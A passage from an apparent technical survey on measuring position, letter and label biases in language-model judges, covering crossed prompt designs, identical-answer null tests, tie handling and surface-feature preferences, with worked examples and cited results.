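| 1 | +1 | +1 | 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.5 | 1.6 | 83% |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.5 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.5 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.5 | 1.0 | 73% |

A researcher who sees only the log-odds can work back to the three terms. In the usual layout, the average of 1.6 and 0 is 0.8, which is c, and half their difference is also 0.8, which is s + l. In the odd layout, the average of 0.6 and 1.0 is again 0.8, and half their difference is (0.6 − 1.0)/2 = −0.2, which is s − l. Then:

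s = (0.8 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.3

l = (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.5

The ordinary swap gives only the sum of the position and letter biases, s + l = 0.8. *BayesJudge* proves that the log-odds from the two orders are enough to find a judge's position bias, but the proof assumes that the judge has only one bias. If the judge also has a letter bias, this method gives the sum of the two.

The two biases can also cancel in the sum. Suppose s is 0.5 and l is −0.5, so the judge leans towards the first slot and towards the letter B. In the usual layout its log-odds are 0.8 in both orders, so the swap shows no bias. In the odd layout they are 1.8 and −0.2. Something like this seems to have happened to Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag, a benchmark of four-option questions about how a scene continues. Wei and colleagues found that it changed its choice on 53% of questions when they reversed only the letters and 51% when they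 reversed only the order, but 28% when they reversed both.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports that the 2026 language-model judges it tested hardly changed their verdicts after an ordinary swap. The most likely reason is that their position and letter biases are both small, though a swap alone can't rule out larger biases that cancel. Cancelling biases do little harm as long as the prompt format stays the same, but if someone replaces the letters with other labels, the letter bias no longer offsets the position bias.

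### When the odd layout changes the judgement

Few texts list B before A, so this unusual layout may itself affect the judge's choices. The four prompts can be used to check for this because they give four numbers, while the model has only three terms. If the three-term model is right, both layouts have the same average, c. Suppose instead that the B-first layout gives 0.3 and 0.7. Half their difference is still −0.2, so the estimates of s and l don't change. But their average is 0.5, compared with 0.8 in the usual layout, so the judge's preference for X is weaker when B comes first.

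A fourth term describes this:

log-odds of choosing X = c + s·a + l·b + m·a·b

The product a·b is +1 in the usual layout and −1 in the odd one, so the two averages are c + m = 0.8 and c − m = 0.5. This gives m = (0.8 − 0.5)/2 = 0.15 and c = 0.65. The value of c is the midpoint of the two averages and doesn't describe either layout. Nobody would use the odd layout in practice, so an actual evaluation should use the 0.8 from the usual layout.

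When m is averaged over many pairs, X has to be the better answer by some outside standard, such as a human vote. This is because exchanging the names X and Y reverses the signs of c and m but not those of s and l. If X is just whichever answer came first in the file, a judge that becomes less decisive in the odd layout will have a positive m on about half of the pairs and a negative m on the rest, so the average will be close to zero. Using the judge's own choice in the usual layout as X doesn't work either, since some of those preferences are partly luck and would shrink in any second measurement.

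The check also cannot detect whether the odd layout strengthens or weakens the position bias or the letter bias, because it uses all four numbers to estimate its four terms. With labels that have no customary order, such as K and R, neither layout is odd, but the letter bias measured with them provides little evidence about the bias between A and B.

### Where the log-odds come from

The formula needs a probability for each answer, usually taken from the first token of the judge's reply. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows that this can give badly wrong results. Three Qwen3 judges began their replies with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. A program can still compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" at that token, but on those pairs the probability was higher for whichever answer came first. This method overstated position bias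 in every condition tested. It moved the measured bias by 42 points while accuracy moved by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. For Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, under 3% of replies began with something other than a verdict.

In the crossed design, this error would add to s and change l little, so a judge with a letter bias could appear to have a position bias as well. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often the judge begins with a verdict. They also found that some judges opened with one letter, then reasoned and chose the other, on up to 5.5% of pairs.

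For judges that write a comparison first, the researcher can send each prompt repeatedly and estimate the log-odds from the counts. If X wins 15 of 20 runs, the log-odds are about ln(15/5) = 1.1. If X wins all 20, the formula gives infinity, so the usual remedy is to add half a win to each side, giving ln(20.5/0.5) ≈ 3.7. Running four prompts 20 times each takes 80 calls per pair, so it makes sense to test only a random sample of pairs.

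### A preference for B in film reviews

Letter bias is easy to mistake for something else, as Papadatos and Freedman (2024) nearly did in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*. They wanted to study when a model agrees with clearly wrong human judgements, so they first had to check that it could recognise the right ones. They showed Llama 2 7B Chat short extracts from a set of 10,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, and asked whether each was "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". The prompt ended with the start of a reply, up to an opening bracket, so that the next token would be a letter. They used the model's scores for the two letters to calculate its confidence in the correct one, between 0 and 1.

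The model classified 100% of the positive reviews correctly but only 15% of the negative ones, because it picked "(B) Positive" for almost everything. It might have a positivity bias, or a recency bias that favours the last choice listed. Both biases are known from people who fill in surveys.

First they exchanged the words, which gave "(A) Positive" and "(B) Negative". The model now leaned towards "(B) Negative", so positivity was out and recency looked right. Then they moved B to the top. A model with a recency bias should have switched to A, which now came last, but it went on choosing B. The third explanation, a preference for the letter B, had not occurred to them until then. Only that one fits all four layouts:

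| Choices in order | Positivity predicts | Recency predicts | Letter B predicts | Llama 2 leaned towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Negative, (B) Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| (A) Positive, (B) Negative | Positive | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| (B) Positive, (A) Negative | Positive | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| (B) Negative, (A) Positive | Positive | Positive | Negative | Negative |

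These are the four prompts of the crossed design. If Papadatos and Freedman had stopped after the first two, they would have reported a recency bias that didn't exist. They also noticed that the model was less confident when B came first, which is consistent with a positive m, and attributed this to the unusual layout.

The final test replaced the labels A and B with "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative". Accuracy was now 75% on positive reviews and 96% on negative ones. The set was balanced, so overall accuracy was about 86%, up from about 58%. Some of that gain may have come from an easier task, because P and N are the initials of the words they stand for. Accuracy was now 21 points higher on negative reviews, which could be due to the letter N, the second slot or how the model reads reviews. Testing only one layout can't show which.

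The task was classification with two options, not a comparison of two answers, so the result doesn't show whether a modern judge prefers B. The episode is still useful as history because the same method works unchanged on judges and the first, wrong conclusion was a natural one to draw.

### Shuffling and removing the letters

Most of the early evidence on letters comes from multiple-choice exams. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Chujie Zheng (not the Zheng of the earlier test of chat judges) and colleagues (2023) studied 20 models on three benchmarks. The habits they found were large. Llama 30B's accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, was 53.1% before they moved any answers. It rose to 68.2% when they moved every correct answer to A and fell to 41.2% when they moved them all to D.

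One measure of the habit is the recall spread, which is the standard deviation of the model's recalls across the letters. A letter's recall is the share of questions the model gets right among those where that letter is the correct answer. A model that overuses A will be right on nearly all the questions where A is correct and wrong on many of the others. If the recalls for two letters are 80% and 60%, each is 10 points from the mean of 70%, so the spread is 10 points. Unlike a count of A's, the recall spread isn't distorted when A is correct more often than B, but it does require known right answers.

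To separate letter from slot, they ran two experiments. In one they shuffled the letters, so that the options might appear as B, D, A, C from top to bottom. In the other they removed the letters and had the model give the text of its chosen option. These are the results for GPT-3.5, together with some milder changes to the prompt:

| Prompt | Recall spread, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | Recall spread, ARC | Accuracy, ARC |
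|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (A, B, C, D) | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |
| Numbers (1, 2, 3, 4) | 3.8 | 65.8% | 2.1 | 82.3% |
| Small letters (a, b, c, d) | 6.8 | 67.0% | 2.1 | 83.1% |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 6.1 | 66.3% | 3.9 | 84.2% |

ARC is a set of school science questions. In the shuffled version, each letter no longer has a fixed position, so a position bias would average out across the letters and the spread would fall. Instead, the spread stayed almost the same when the letters were shuffled and nearly vanished when they were removed. Both results suggest that the letters were the main cause for GPT-3.5. The pattern held for most of the other models, including in versions with two options.

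These results have two limitations. Shuffling lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by three to four points, so the strange layout did affect its judgement. Removing the letters also changed how the models answered, which can itself alter a position bias. GPT-3.5 had to write out its chosen option instead of giving its letter, and for the open models the researchers compared how probable each option was as a continuation.

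The bias that remained without letters was slight for GPT-3.5 and Llama 13B but still pronounced for Llama 30B and Falcon 40B. For two Llama 2 models, the spread on MMLU and ARC rose a little, as the formula predicts if s and l had opposite signs and only l disappeared.

The conclusion that letters matter more than slots does not hold generally. Wei and colleagues tested PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and a later version of GPT-3.5 on six benchmarks, and in 17 of 18 cases changing the order altered more choices than changing the letters. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 changed 31.0% of its choices with the order and 24.2% with the letters. The two papers measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. The recall spread measures only a consistent preference for certain letters. A count of changed choices also includes preferences that vary from question to question and any changes due to chance,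 and Wei and colleagues had no baseline from repeated runs of the same prompt to show how many were due to chance. Neither result replaces running the four prompts on a judge in use today.

### A-bias and the letter I

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, looked for a reason why a model would prefer a letter at all. They put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, run by the US Census Bureau, to 43 models. With the answers in random order, they defined:

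A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

where k is the number of choices. A model that picks A 70% of the time on a two-choice question has an A-bias of 0.20. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer.

Up to this point, the option labelled A always came first, so A-bias was an order effect in the sense used here. A follow-up with five families of older models randomised the letters as well as the order, which is the crossed design, and collected 3,000 responses from each model to each question. Both biases appeared on most questions. Letter bias was more common, and position bias declined more than letter bias as models got larger.

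They suspected that models favor A because "A" so often begins an English sentence. "I" begins sentences even more often, so they replaced the label B with I. The small models now preferred I to A. The explanation correctly predicted this new preference, which is good evidence for it, at least for small models. It does not explain why Llama 2 preferred B in the film reviews. A reader of that article suggested that exam writers overuse B, and recalled a state test on which 38% of the answers were B, but nobody there tested the idea.

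With labels that are about equally frequent in English, such as R, S and N, letter bias became somewhat less common, but position bias became considerably more common. A model with no strong preference among the labels seems to choose by position instead. New labels may therefore reduce l while raising s, so a researcher who relabels the answers to remove a letter bias has to measure the position bias again.

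All of these models are old, and many were base models never trained to follow instructions, so the sizes of their biases are not evidence of how biased current judges are.

### Comparing two sets of labels

A test that takes less compute keeps the answers in the same order, labels them A and B in one call and 1 and 2 in another, and checks whether the judge picks the same answer both times. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, used this test on three judges that had to choose between a factual and a made-up answer. Low agreement between the two calls is supposed to indicate that the judge is choosing by label.

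GLM-5.2 scored 0.61 on Turkish pairs. The paper calls this figure "selection accuracy", but it lists accuracy at finding the factual answer separately, so the figure is presumably the rate of agreement. Ballı read the test items and found a fault in them. A five-token limit meant for the judges' replies had also applied to the model that wrote the false answers, cutting them off after about two words. In 12.2% of the items, the "false" answer was a copy of the true one. With the limit corrected, GLM-5.2 scored 1.00.

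The items therefore explain the low score. When neither answer gives the judge much basis for choosing, small influences such as labels or chance can decide the verdict. The perfect score also depends on the items, because an obvious difference in quality will outweigh a moderate letter bias. The test is informative only on pairs that are reasonably close in quality.

Even on suitable pairs, a judge can give the same verdict in the lettered and numbered versions and still be biased towards a position or a label. With X first, the log-odds are c + s + l under the letters and c + s + l′ under the numbers, where l′ is the bias towards 1. Relabelling can therefore change the verdict only if l and l′ differ. A judge that always picks A and always picks 1 gives the same verdict in both versions, and so does one that always picks the first slot. Disagreement may be due to chance, so this test needs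 a repeat baseline as much as the swap does.

Letters and numbers also share an order, so B and 2 are both the second label. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that asks models to choose the moral of a fable from five options. DeepSeek V3 picked the last option in 14% of cases, although it was correct in about 20%, and did so with both letters and numbers. This could be a position bias or a bias against whatever label ends the list. On 100 fables, Llama 3.3 70B was three points more accurate with numbers and Gemini 2.0 Flash three points more accurate with letters, but differences that small could easily be chance.

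*CalibraEval* has the advantage of using real pairwise judges. It used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well each judge's verdicts agreed across rearranged prompts. Kappa is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 answer pairs, GPT-3.5 scored 0.20, Qwen-72B 0.78 and GPT-4o 0.83. GPT-3.5's verdicts were so inconsistent that it is close to useless as a judge of these pairs, whatever the cause of the inconsistency.

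To see which bias mattered, Li and colleagues fitted two reduced versions of their correction. One used only prompts 1 and 4, where the slots change, and raised GPT-3.5's kappa from 0.20 to 0.27. The other used prompts 1 and 2 and also raised it to 0.27. Combining the two raised it to 0.32. Li and colleagues took the gain from the second version as a sign of letter bias, but prompts 1 and 2 are the ordinary swap, in which slots and letters both change. The fitting did not use the prompt that changes only the letters. The experiment therefore supports a position bias in GPT-3.5 fairly directly, but a letter bias only by inference.

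### Labels that mean something

Researchers who replace the letters A and B sometimes choose labels that describe the answers, such as "baseline" and "new". These labels can bias the judge more than the letters did, because A and B mean almost nothing.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram studied this in typed decision models, which write no text (*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, October 2026). Every option has a short label and a written definition, for example "billing" and "invoices, payments and refunds", and the model is supposed to follow the definition. On ordinary classification tasks, one of the models, LAYA-TD, was right 84.9% of the time with labels and definitions, and 85.6% of the time with all the definitions deleted. When the researchers gave each class the label of another class but left its definition correct, accuracy fell to 13.6% because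 the model was following the labels.

They then built a set of support tickets for which only the definitions contained the rule. LAYA-TD got 74.2% right with the labels "escalate" and "hold", and 89.3% with A and B. Swapping A and B changed its result by only 0.2 points, compared with 3.1 points for an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-7B.

An earlier version of this test suggested a much stronger letter or position preference, with exchanging the letters moving LAYA-TD by 6.6 points and Qwen2.5-7B by 15.3. But one option had a detailed definition and the other only "none of the above applies". Most of the effect went away once Azizi and colleagues made the two definitions equally specific, and they concluded that they had been measuring a preference for the more specific text. The same problem could arise in pairwise judging when one answer is far more detailed than the other, so s and l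 are worth estimating on evenly matched pairs as well.

The study's most convincing evidence comes from changing the code that prepares the models' input. Another model, VON, gave identical results under all labels because its software never includes the label in the model's input. Azizi and colleagues removed the label from LAYA-TD's input in the same way, without changing the model, and its accuracy became the same under every set of labels. When they added labels to VON's input, its accuracy under misleading labels dropped from 85.1% to 22.8%.

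*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) reports a similar result for language models that annotate text. When the researchers reassigned the definitions among the labels, the models used a label's original meaning in 55.8% of cases on one dataset and the new definition in 10.8%. In pairwise judging, the closest equivalent is a label that names the model behind an answer. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, several typed decision models chose an answer once it was labeled with the name of a famous model.

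Instructions don't solve the problem. Telling LAYA-TD that the labels were arbitrary improved its accuracy by 1.4 points, while changing the labels improved it by 15.1 points. On the exam questions used by Chujie Zheng and colleagues, an instruction to avoid bias slightly increased GPT-3.5's recall spread.

Azizi and colleagues recommend calling the judge twice with different labels, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the probabilities. If the judge's probabilities are stable when a call is repeated, a difference proves that the labels influence them. It doesn't show which label set is biased or whether the judge also has a position bias. No difference means only that the two label sets have the same influence on the pairs tested.

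Removing the labels from the input isolates more, since any remaining preference must come from the slot or the content. This works for a typed decision model, which can return a probability for each option without naming it. A judge that replies in words must refer to an answer somehow. Copying out a long answer is impractical, and "the first one" is itself a label that can't be separated from its slot by rearranging the answers.

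## Testing the judge on identical and equally good answers

The crossed design balances out the content of the answers by showing them in every combination of slot and letter. A null pair takes a different route, because its two answers have no difference in quality to find. The simplest null pair is one answer printed twice:

```
Question: Why does ice float on water?

Answer A: Water expands when it freezes, so ice is less dense
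than liquid water.

Answer B: Water expands when it freezes, so ice is less dense
than liquid water.

Which answer is better? Reply with A, B or tie.
```

If a judge replies "A" to many prompts like this one, where the two answers are identical, only the slot, the letter or chance can explain the choice. If the answers are equally good but worded differently, a surface feature such as length or formatting could also explain it.

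### Copies, blank answers and different answers

Exact copies are the easiest null pairs to make, and they are indisputably equally good. Swapping them leaves the prompt unchanged, so a second call only repeats the first. Bias shows instead in how often the judge picks each slot. A judge that has to choose and has no preference for either slot will pick each about half the time.

If the judge's probabilities are available, using identical answers also reduces the crossed design from four prompts to two. The content preference c is zero, so the log-odds of choosing the first slot are s + l in the usual layout and s − l in the odd one, and both biases can be calculated as before. However, a judge may treat identical texts as a special case, so the measured biases may not apply to real comparisons.

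Blank answers are identical answers that are empty or contain only spaces. They show what a judge does when both models return nothing, which can happen in a large automated evaluation. Choosing between two blanks is clearly an error, but it is weak evidence of how the judge compares real answers.

Pairs of different but equally good answers are closest to what a judge normally compares. Unlike pairs of identical answers, they can also reveal a preference for surface features. However, it is hard to establish that two different answers are equally good.

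Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, produced pairs of equivalent answers in two ways. For some pairs, they wrote both answers from the same checklist of required points and varied only the wording. For others, they used code for tasks with a limited set of possible inputs, so that a program could run both pieces of code on every input and confirm that the results matched. They also prepared 51 pairs of differently worded benchmark answers, but report no result for them because no human had checked that the answers were equivalent.

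In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) had two annotators examine 200 pairs of answers that reached the same conclusion but presented their evidence differently. Both annotators called the answers equivalent in 183 pairs, so the other 17 are doubtful as null pairs.

Equal scores from the judge don't reliably show that two answers are equally good. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers separately from 0 to 100 and found 3,662 pairs with equal scores in which one answer was better by an outside standard. When GPT-5 compared the answers in these pairs directly, with ties allowed, it chose one of them on 97.9% of the pairs and was 78.5% accurate. A researcher who treated these pairs as null pairs would have mistaken many correct verdicts for bias.

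### What permission to tie changes

When a prompt allows ties, "tie" is the correct reply to a null pair (two identical or equally good answers), and any other valid reply is a false preference. But allowing ties can also hide a judge's leaning toward one position or letter.

Suppose a judge scores each prompt on a scale where positive numbers favour the first slot, and calls a tie between −0.5 and 0.5. Its order effect adds 0.4 to every score. Two identical answers then score 0.4, so the judge always calls a tie. If the prompt didn't allow ties, it would pick the first slot every time.

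Now suppose answer X has a slight advantage of 0.3. With X first, the total is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and X wins. With X second, the total is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, which is a tie. The order effect, which did not show up when the answers were identical, now changes X's result from a win to a tie.

Zheng and colleagues had already reported a large gap of this kind in 2023. Their judges always called a tie on two identical answers but strongly favoured the first slot on pairs of very similar answers.

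Soumik found little position bias in five judges and concluded that it had become negligible, but this measurement used only 50 pairs of identical answers, with ties allowed. The same study has evidence that order still mattered when the answers differed. On LLMBar, a benchmark where the worse answer has some superficial appeal, Soumik compared a single verdict with a rule that declares a tie whenever the two orders disagree. The rule lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 11.1 points. Since the rule can only turn verdicts into ties, GPT-4o must have given a correct verdict in one order and a different one in the other on at least 11% of the pairs. Some of these changes may be due to chance. Soumik calls such changes "position sensitivity" to distinguish them from position bias on identical answers.

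Judges also rarely call ties when answers differ. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 compared answers that people had voted on, and called a tie on only 4.25% of the single-turn queries. It had trouble recognising the ties that people had called, including when both answers were poor. Always calling a tie on identical answers is therefore weak evidence that a judge will do so on different answers of equal quality.

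### Dark current

Usami and colleagues borrow a term from light sensors, which produce a small electric current even in complete darkness. A judge's dark current is the share of replies that name a winner when there is nothing to choose between and a tie is allowed:

dark current = replies that name a winner / all replies on pairs with no difference

The first version of their paper calculated this share over copies and blanks together. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had a dark current of 66.7% (80 of 120 calls). The revised version separates the two types of input and shows that the model tied on all 40 calls with ordinary copies and named a winner on all 80 calls with blanks.

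Usami and colleagues do not treat these calls as 120 independent tests. They sent each copy to the judge twice, so the second call was a repetition. All the empty pairs used one prompt and all the pairs that contained only spaces used another, so the 80 errors on blanks came from only two prompts.

Two different answers counted as equally good if they contained the same required points from the checklist, which listed five for each of ten tasks. The answers in a pair differed in wording and by at most five words in length. Each of three judges saw 60 such pairs in both orders and gave 120 verdicts, with ties allowed.

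A false preference on such a pair can be a stable choice, which names the same answer in both orders, a flip, or a one-sided choice, with a tie in one of the orders. A one-sided choice contains one false preference in two calls, so it counts half:

false preference rate = stable share + same-slot share + one-sided share / 2

These are the results, converted from rates into numbers of pairs:

| Judge | Stable | Same slot | One-sided | Tie in both orders | False preferences in 120 verdicts |
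|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 119 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 31 |

For Qwen2.5-32B, the formula gives 0 + 5/60 + (21/60)/2 = 25.8%, or 31 of 120 verdicts. A stricter instruction about ties reduced that number to zero but made the judge worse on pairs with a small real difference.

Llama-3.1-8B had called a tie on every pair of ordinary copies, but here it never called a tie and chose the same slot in both orders on 58 of 60 pairs. The scale in the earlier example can't produce both results. A judge on that scale picks the first slot in both orders only if its order effect is strong enough to cross the tie threshold even when the other answer has a slight advantage, and an effect that strong would also prevent ties on the copies. The model probably called ties on the copies because it recognised that they were identical,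 and stopped once a few words differed. The slots were labelled 1 and 2, so the model could be favouring a slot or a number.

Qwen2.5-14B has almost the same false preference rate as Llama-3.1-8B, but the explanation is different. It made 27 stable choices, and random choices would produce about 30, so only a repeat baseline could distinguish a consistent response to wording from guessing. Most of Qwen2.5-32B's false preferences come from one-sided choices, much as the scale predicts for a judge with a moderate order effect.

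### Passing on 102 copies

Usami and colleagues then tested judges on more natural material. They took 102 prompts from RewardBench 2, 17 from each of its six subsets, with one better and one worse answer to each prompt. The two answers differed by at most 20 words, so length revealed little about which was better. For each prompt, the judge first compared the better answer with an identical copy, and then with the worse answer in both orders.

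The test used two judges, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.6, each with two sets of instructions, which makes four cells. Under the neutral instructions, the judge was to pick the better response, or call a tie if the two were substantially equivalent. Under the strict instructions, it was to pick a winner only when the advantage was large enough to matter in use.

None of the four cells produced a single preference between copies. Zero out of 102 doesn't prove that the true rate is zero, but it puts a limit on it. If a judge names a winner on a share p of such copies, and the items are independent, the probability of 102 ties in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰². Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound:

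p = 1 − 0.05^(1/102) = 2.9%

If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing at least one false preference would have been above 95%. For other sample sizes, the bound is about 3/n, so finding no false preferences in 30 copies would still allow a true rate of almost 10%.

When one answer was worse, both judges missed the threshold for choosing the better one under the strict instructions, scoring 0.539 and 0.745, although they had been perfect on the copies. This is the main reason passing the null test does not certify a judge. A program that replies "tie" to everything would also score 0 out of 102, but it would never find the better answer. Usami and colleagues therefore require a judge to pass both tests, and they later repeated both on 485 other items.

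A pass also applies only to the model and prompt tested. When Usami and colleagues gave the same 102 items to newer judges, gpt-oss picked a winner between identical answers on 2 items under the neutral instructions. Those two errors raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 6%, more than they would accept.

In the experiments with code, the judges declared a tie on every pair of equivalent programs. In a further study of 32 tasks, the researchers left the two programs unchanged but added a third, with a known fault, to the prompt. They told the judge to compare only the other two. Under the neutral instructions, Qwen3.8's rate of correct ties fell from 100% to 85.9%, while gpt-oss stayed at 100%.

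Invalid replies can make a null test misleading too. Another judge, Devstral, often wrapped its verdict in extra formatting that the parser rejected. Under the neutral instructions, this affected 22 of 102 verdicts on copies but 166 of 204 on different answers. Dropping these replies would have left most of the verdicts on copies but very little evidence about whether the judge could find the better answer. Usami and colleagues kept the invalid replies in the count and drew no conclusion about the judge's quality.

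### Order effects that need a difference

Zhao and colleagues used identical answers to investigate an order effect they had found in a study of citations. They took answers to HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several documents, and paired each answer with a version that had the same content plus a display of sources. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash judged these pairs differently depending on which answer came first.

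Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two judges favoured one position regardless of content by showing them pairs of identical answers without citations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned a tie in all 1,200 comparisons and DeepSeek in all 400. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the order effect depends on the citations and isn't a general position bias.

The first half of that conclusion goes slightly too far. The control shows that the order effect requires some difference between the answers, but not that the difference has to be a citation. Llama-3.1-8B also tied on identical answers, yet changing a few words was enough to reveal its bias. A control with two plain answers in slightly different wording would have tested the explanation better.

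### Stable preferences for surface features

GPT-5.5 judged the same citation pairs and chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time. It called the rest ties and never chose the plain answer. The cited answer's win rate differed by only 2.7 points between the two orders, so an ordinary swap test would reveal almost no problem.

To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues varied what they added to the answer. When they added only source titles, GPT-5.5 chose the longer answer in 58.8% of comparisons. When they added a similar amount of empty text instead, it chose the shorter original in 99.5%, so it wasn't just choosing the longer answer. Tests like these need equal content in both answers, since otherwise one could win because it is better.

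Soumik measured a preference for formatting in a similar way. The original pairs always put the answer with headings and lists in slot A, so a preference for formatting could not be separated from a preference for that slot. The measured preference ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. After a revision added mirrored pairs, the preference averaged over both orders ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

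Length has a similar effect on pairs that people consider equal. Mikhailov and colleagues found in PRIMEAPE that the judge picked the longer answer in 68.7% of the cases where human annotators called a tie and the judge did not. This evidence is weaker than a test with controlled answers, because annotators can call a tie even when the answers differ slightly in quality.

An experiment on repetition comes closer to showing a cause. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) noticed that some models keep writing after their final answer, either repeating it or beginning a new question. Judges tended to prefer answers without such repetition. But weaker models repeat themselves more often, so the judges might have been responding to some other fault in the repetitive answers.

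To test this, they took 500 pairs of answers to reasoning problems in which neither answer had the fault. They then added it to one answer by appending the question and answer three more times, and asked OpenAI's o3 to choose, without the option of a tie:

| Where the repetition was | Share of choices for A |
|---|---|
| In neither answer | 65% |
| In answer A | 29% |
| In answer B | 81% |

The clean answer won 71% of the time when the repetition was in A and 81% when it was in B. Nothing else had changed, so the repetition caused the shift. A judge that prefers the clean answer would often choose it in both orders and pass the swap test.

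Whether the preference is a fault depends on what the judge is supposed to measure. If it should measure only correctness, repetition after the final answer is irrelevant. But most readers would find the repetition annoying, and a judge of overall quality could reasonably penalise it. Usami and colleagues make the same caveat about wording. A consistent response to wording counts as an error in their experiment because they defined quality by the checklist alone.

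In Remeli and Hardt's data, repetition mattered mainly when both answers were correct or both were incorrect. Across the 500 pairs, o3 chose A at a rate 52 percentage points lower when the repetition was in A than when it was in B. On 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the rate was only 7 points lower, with a 95% interval from 21 points lower to 6 points higher. Remeli and Hardt conclude that o3 relied on correctness in these cases, though the interval is wide enough to allow a moderate effect. Almost 58% of the comparisons in their wider study had two correct or two incorrect answers, so a preference of this kind could have affected many verdicts.

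## Testing the judge on pairs with a known better answer

Unlike null pairs, where the content gives a judge no reason to prefer either answer, pairs with a known better answer show how far the judge follows the content. The better answer may be the correct solution to a mathematics problem, or the original version of a text that a researcher has copied and damaged. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built 1,858 pairs in *Tampered ML* by planting one methodological flaw in a copy of each research proposal.

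When the better answer in each pair is known, a researcher can compare the judge's accuracy when that answer comes first with its accuracy when it comes second. The judge needs to see each pair only once. Suppose a coin toss decides the order of each pair, and the judge is right on 90% of the pairs with the better answer first and 60% of the others. The coin toss makes the two groups about equally hard, so the 30-point gap must come from the order or from chance. Without random ordering, the second group might contain harder pairs.

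The check therefore also works on old verdicts from an evaluation that judged each pair in only one order, if that order was random and someone can identify the better answer in enough of the pairs.

### Accuracies that sum to one

A simple identity shows how much of a judge's accuracy comes from content. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) used it to test whether models could find the right answer to four-option questions from a Ukrainian exam for human judges without seeing the questions. A model that favours A will score well wherever A is right, so a high score alone is weak evidence that the model can recognise the right option. Ovcharov therefore took 400 items, hid the questions, and moved the right option into each of the four slots in turn.

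Suppose a model's choice doesn't depend on what the options say. It picks the first slot on a share q1 of the items, the second on q2, and so on. When the right option is in the first slot, the model is right exactly when it picks that slot, so its accuracy is q1. The same holds for the other slots:

sum of the four accuracies = q1 + q2 + q3 + q4 = 1

This is true however strongly the model favours one slot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the last slot 45.0% of the time and the first only 7.7%. It was right on 65.0% of items when the right option came last and on 12.2% when it came first. Its four accuracies added up to 1.427, so it recognised some right options despite this preference. GPT-5.6 had almost no slot preference, and its accuracies added up to 2.009. Nova Pro, a weaker model, reached 1.085, which is too close to 1 to rule out chance.

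Each slot kept the same label throughout this test, so the results can't separate a bias about slots from a bias about labels. Sonnet 4.6 avoided the first slot about equally with Latin letters, Cyrillic letters and digits, which Ovcharov takes as evidence that its bias is mainly positional. But an aversion to the first label in a sequence, such as A or 1, would produce the same result.

For a pairwise judge, let p1 be the accuracy when the better answer is first and p2 the accuracy when it is second. A judge that ignores content and picks the first slot on a share q of the pairs has p1 = q and p2 = 1 − q. The amount by which the sum exceeds 1 is twice the content part calculated for the order swap, with the better answer as X:

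excess over one = p1 + p2 − 1

In the example, the sum is 0.90 + 0.60 = 1.50 and the excess is 0.50. A perfect judge would have an excess of 1. The example judge also favours the first slot. It picks the first answer on 90% of the pairs where the first answer is better and on 40% of the pairs where the second is better, or 65% overall if the two groups are equal in size.

The excess can distinguish a judge that follows the content from one that guesses, which the count of A's could not. Suppose, as in the model used for that count, that the judge follows the content on some pairs, always choosing the better answer, and decides the rest by habit or chance. The accuracies for the two slots then add up to 2 on the pairs decided by content and to 1 on the rest. The excess over 1 across all pairs is therefore the share on which the judge follows the content, which is half here.

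### Misleading content, ties and wrong keys

A sum of 1 doesn't prove that the judge ignored the content. A judge that always picks the longer answer bases its choices entirely on the answers, but its sum is 1 if the longer answer is better in half of the pairs.

The two accuracies can also add up to less than 1, when the content leads the judge to pick the worse answer more often than the better one. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, a typical typed decision model was right on 99% of pairs, but on only 42% after GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten the better answer in an emotional tone. The better answer came first in half of the pairs, so the two accuracies must have added up to about 0.84.

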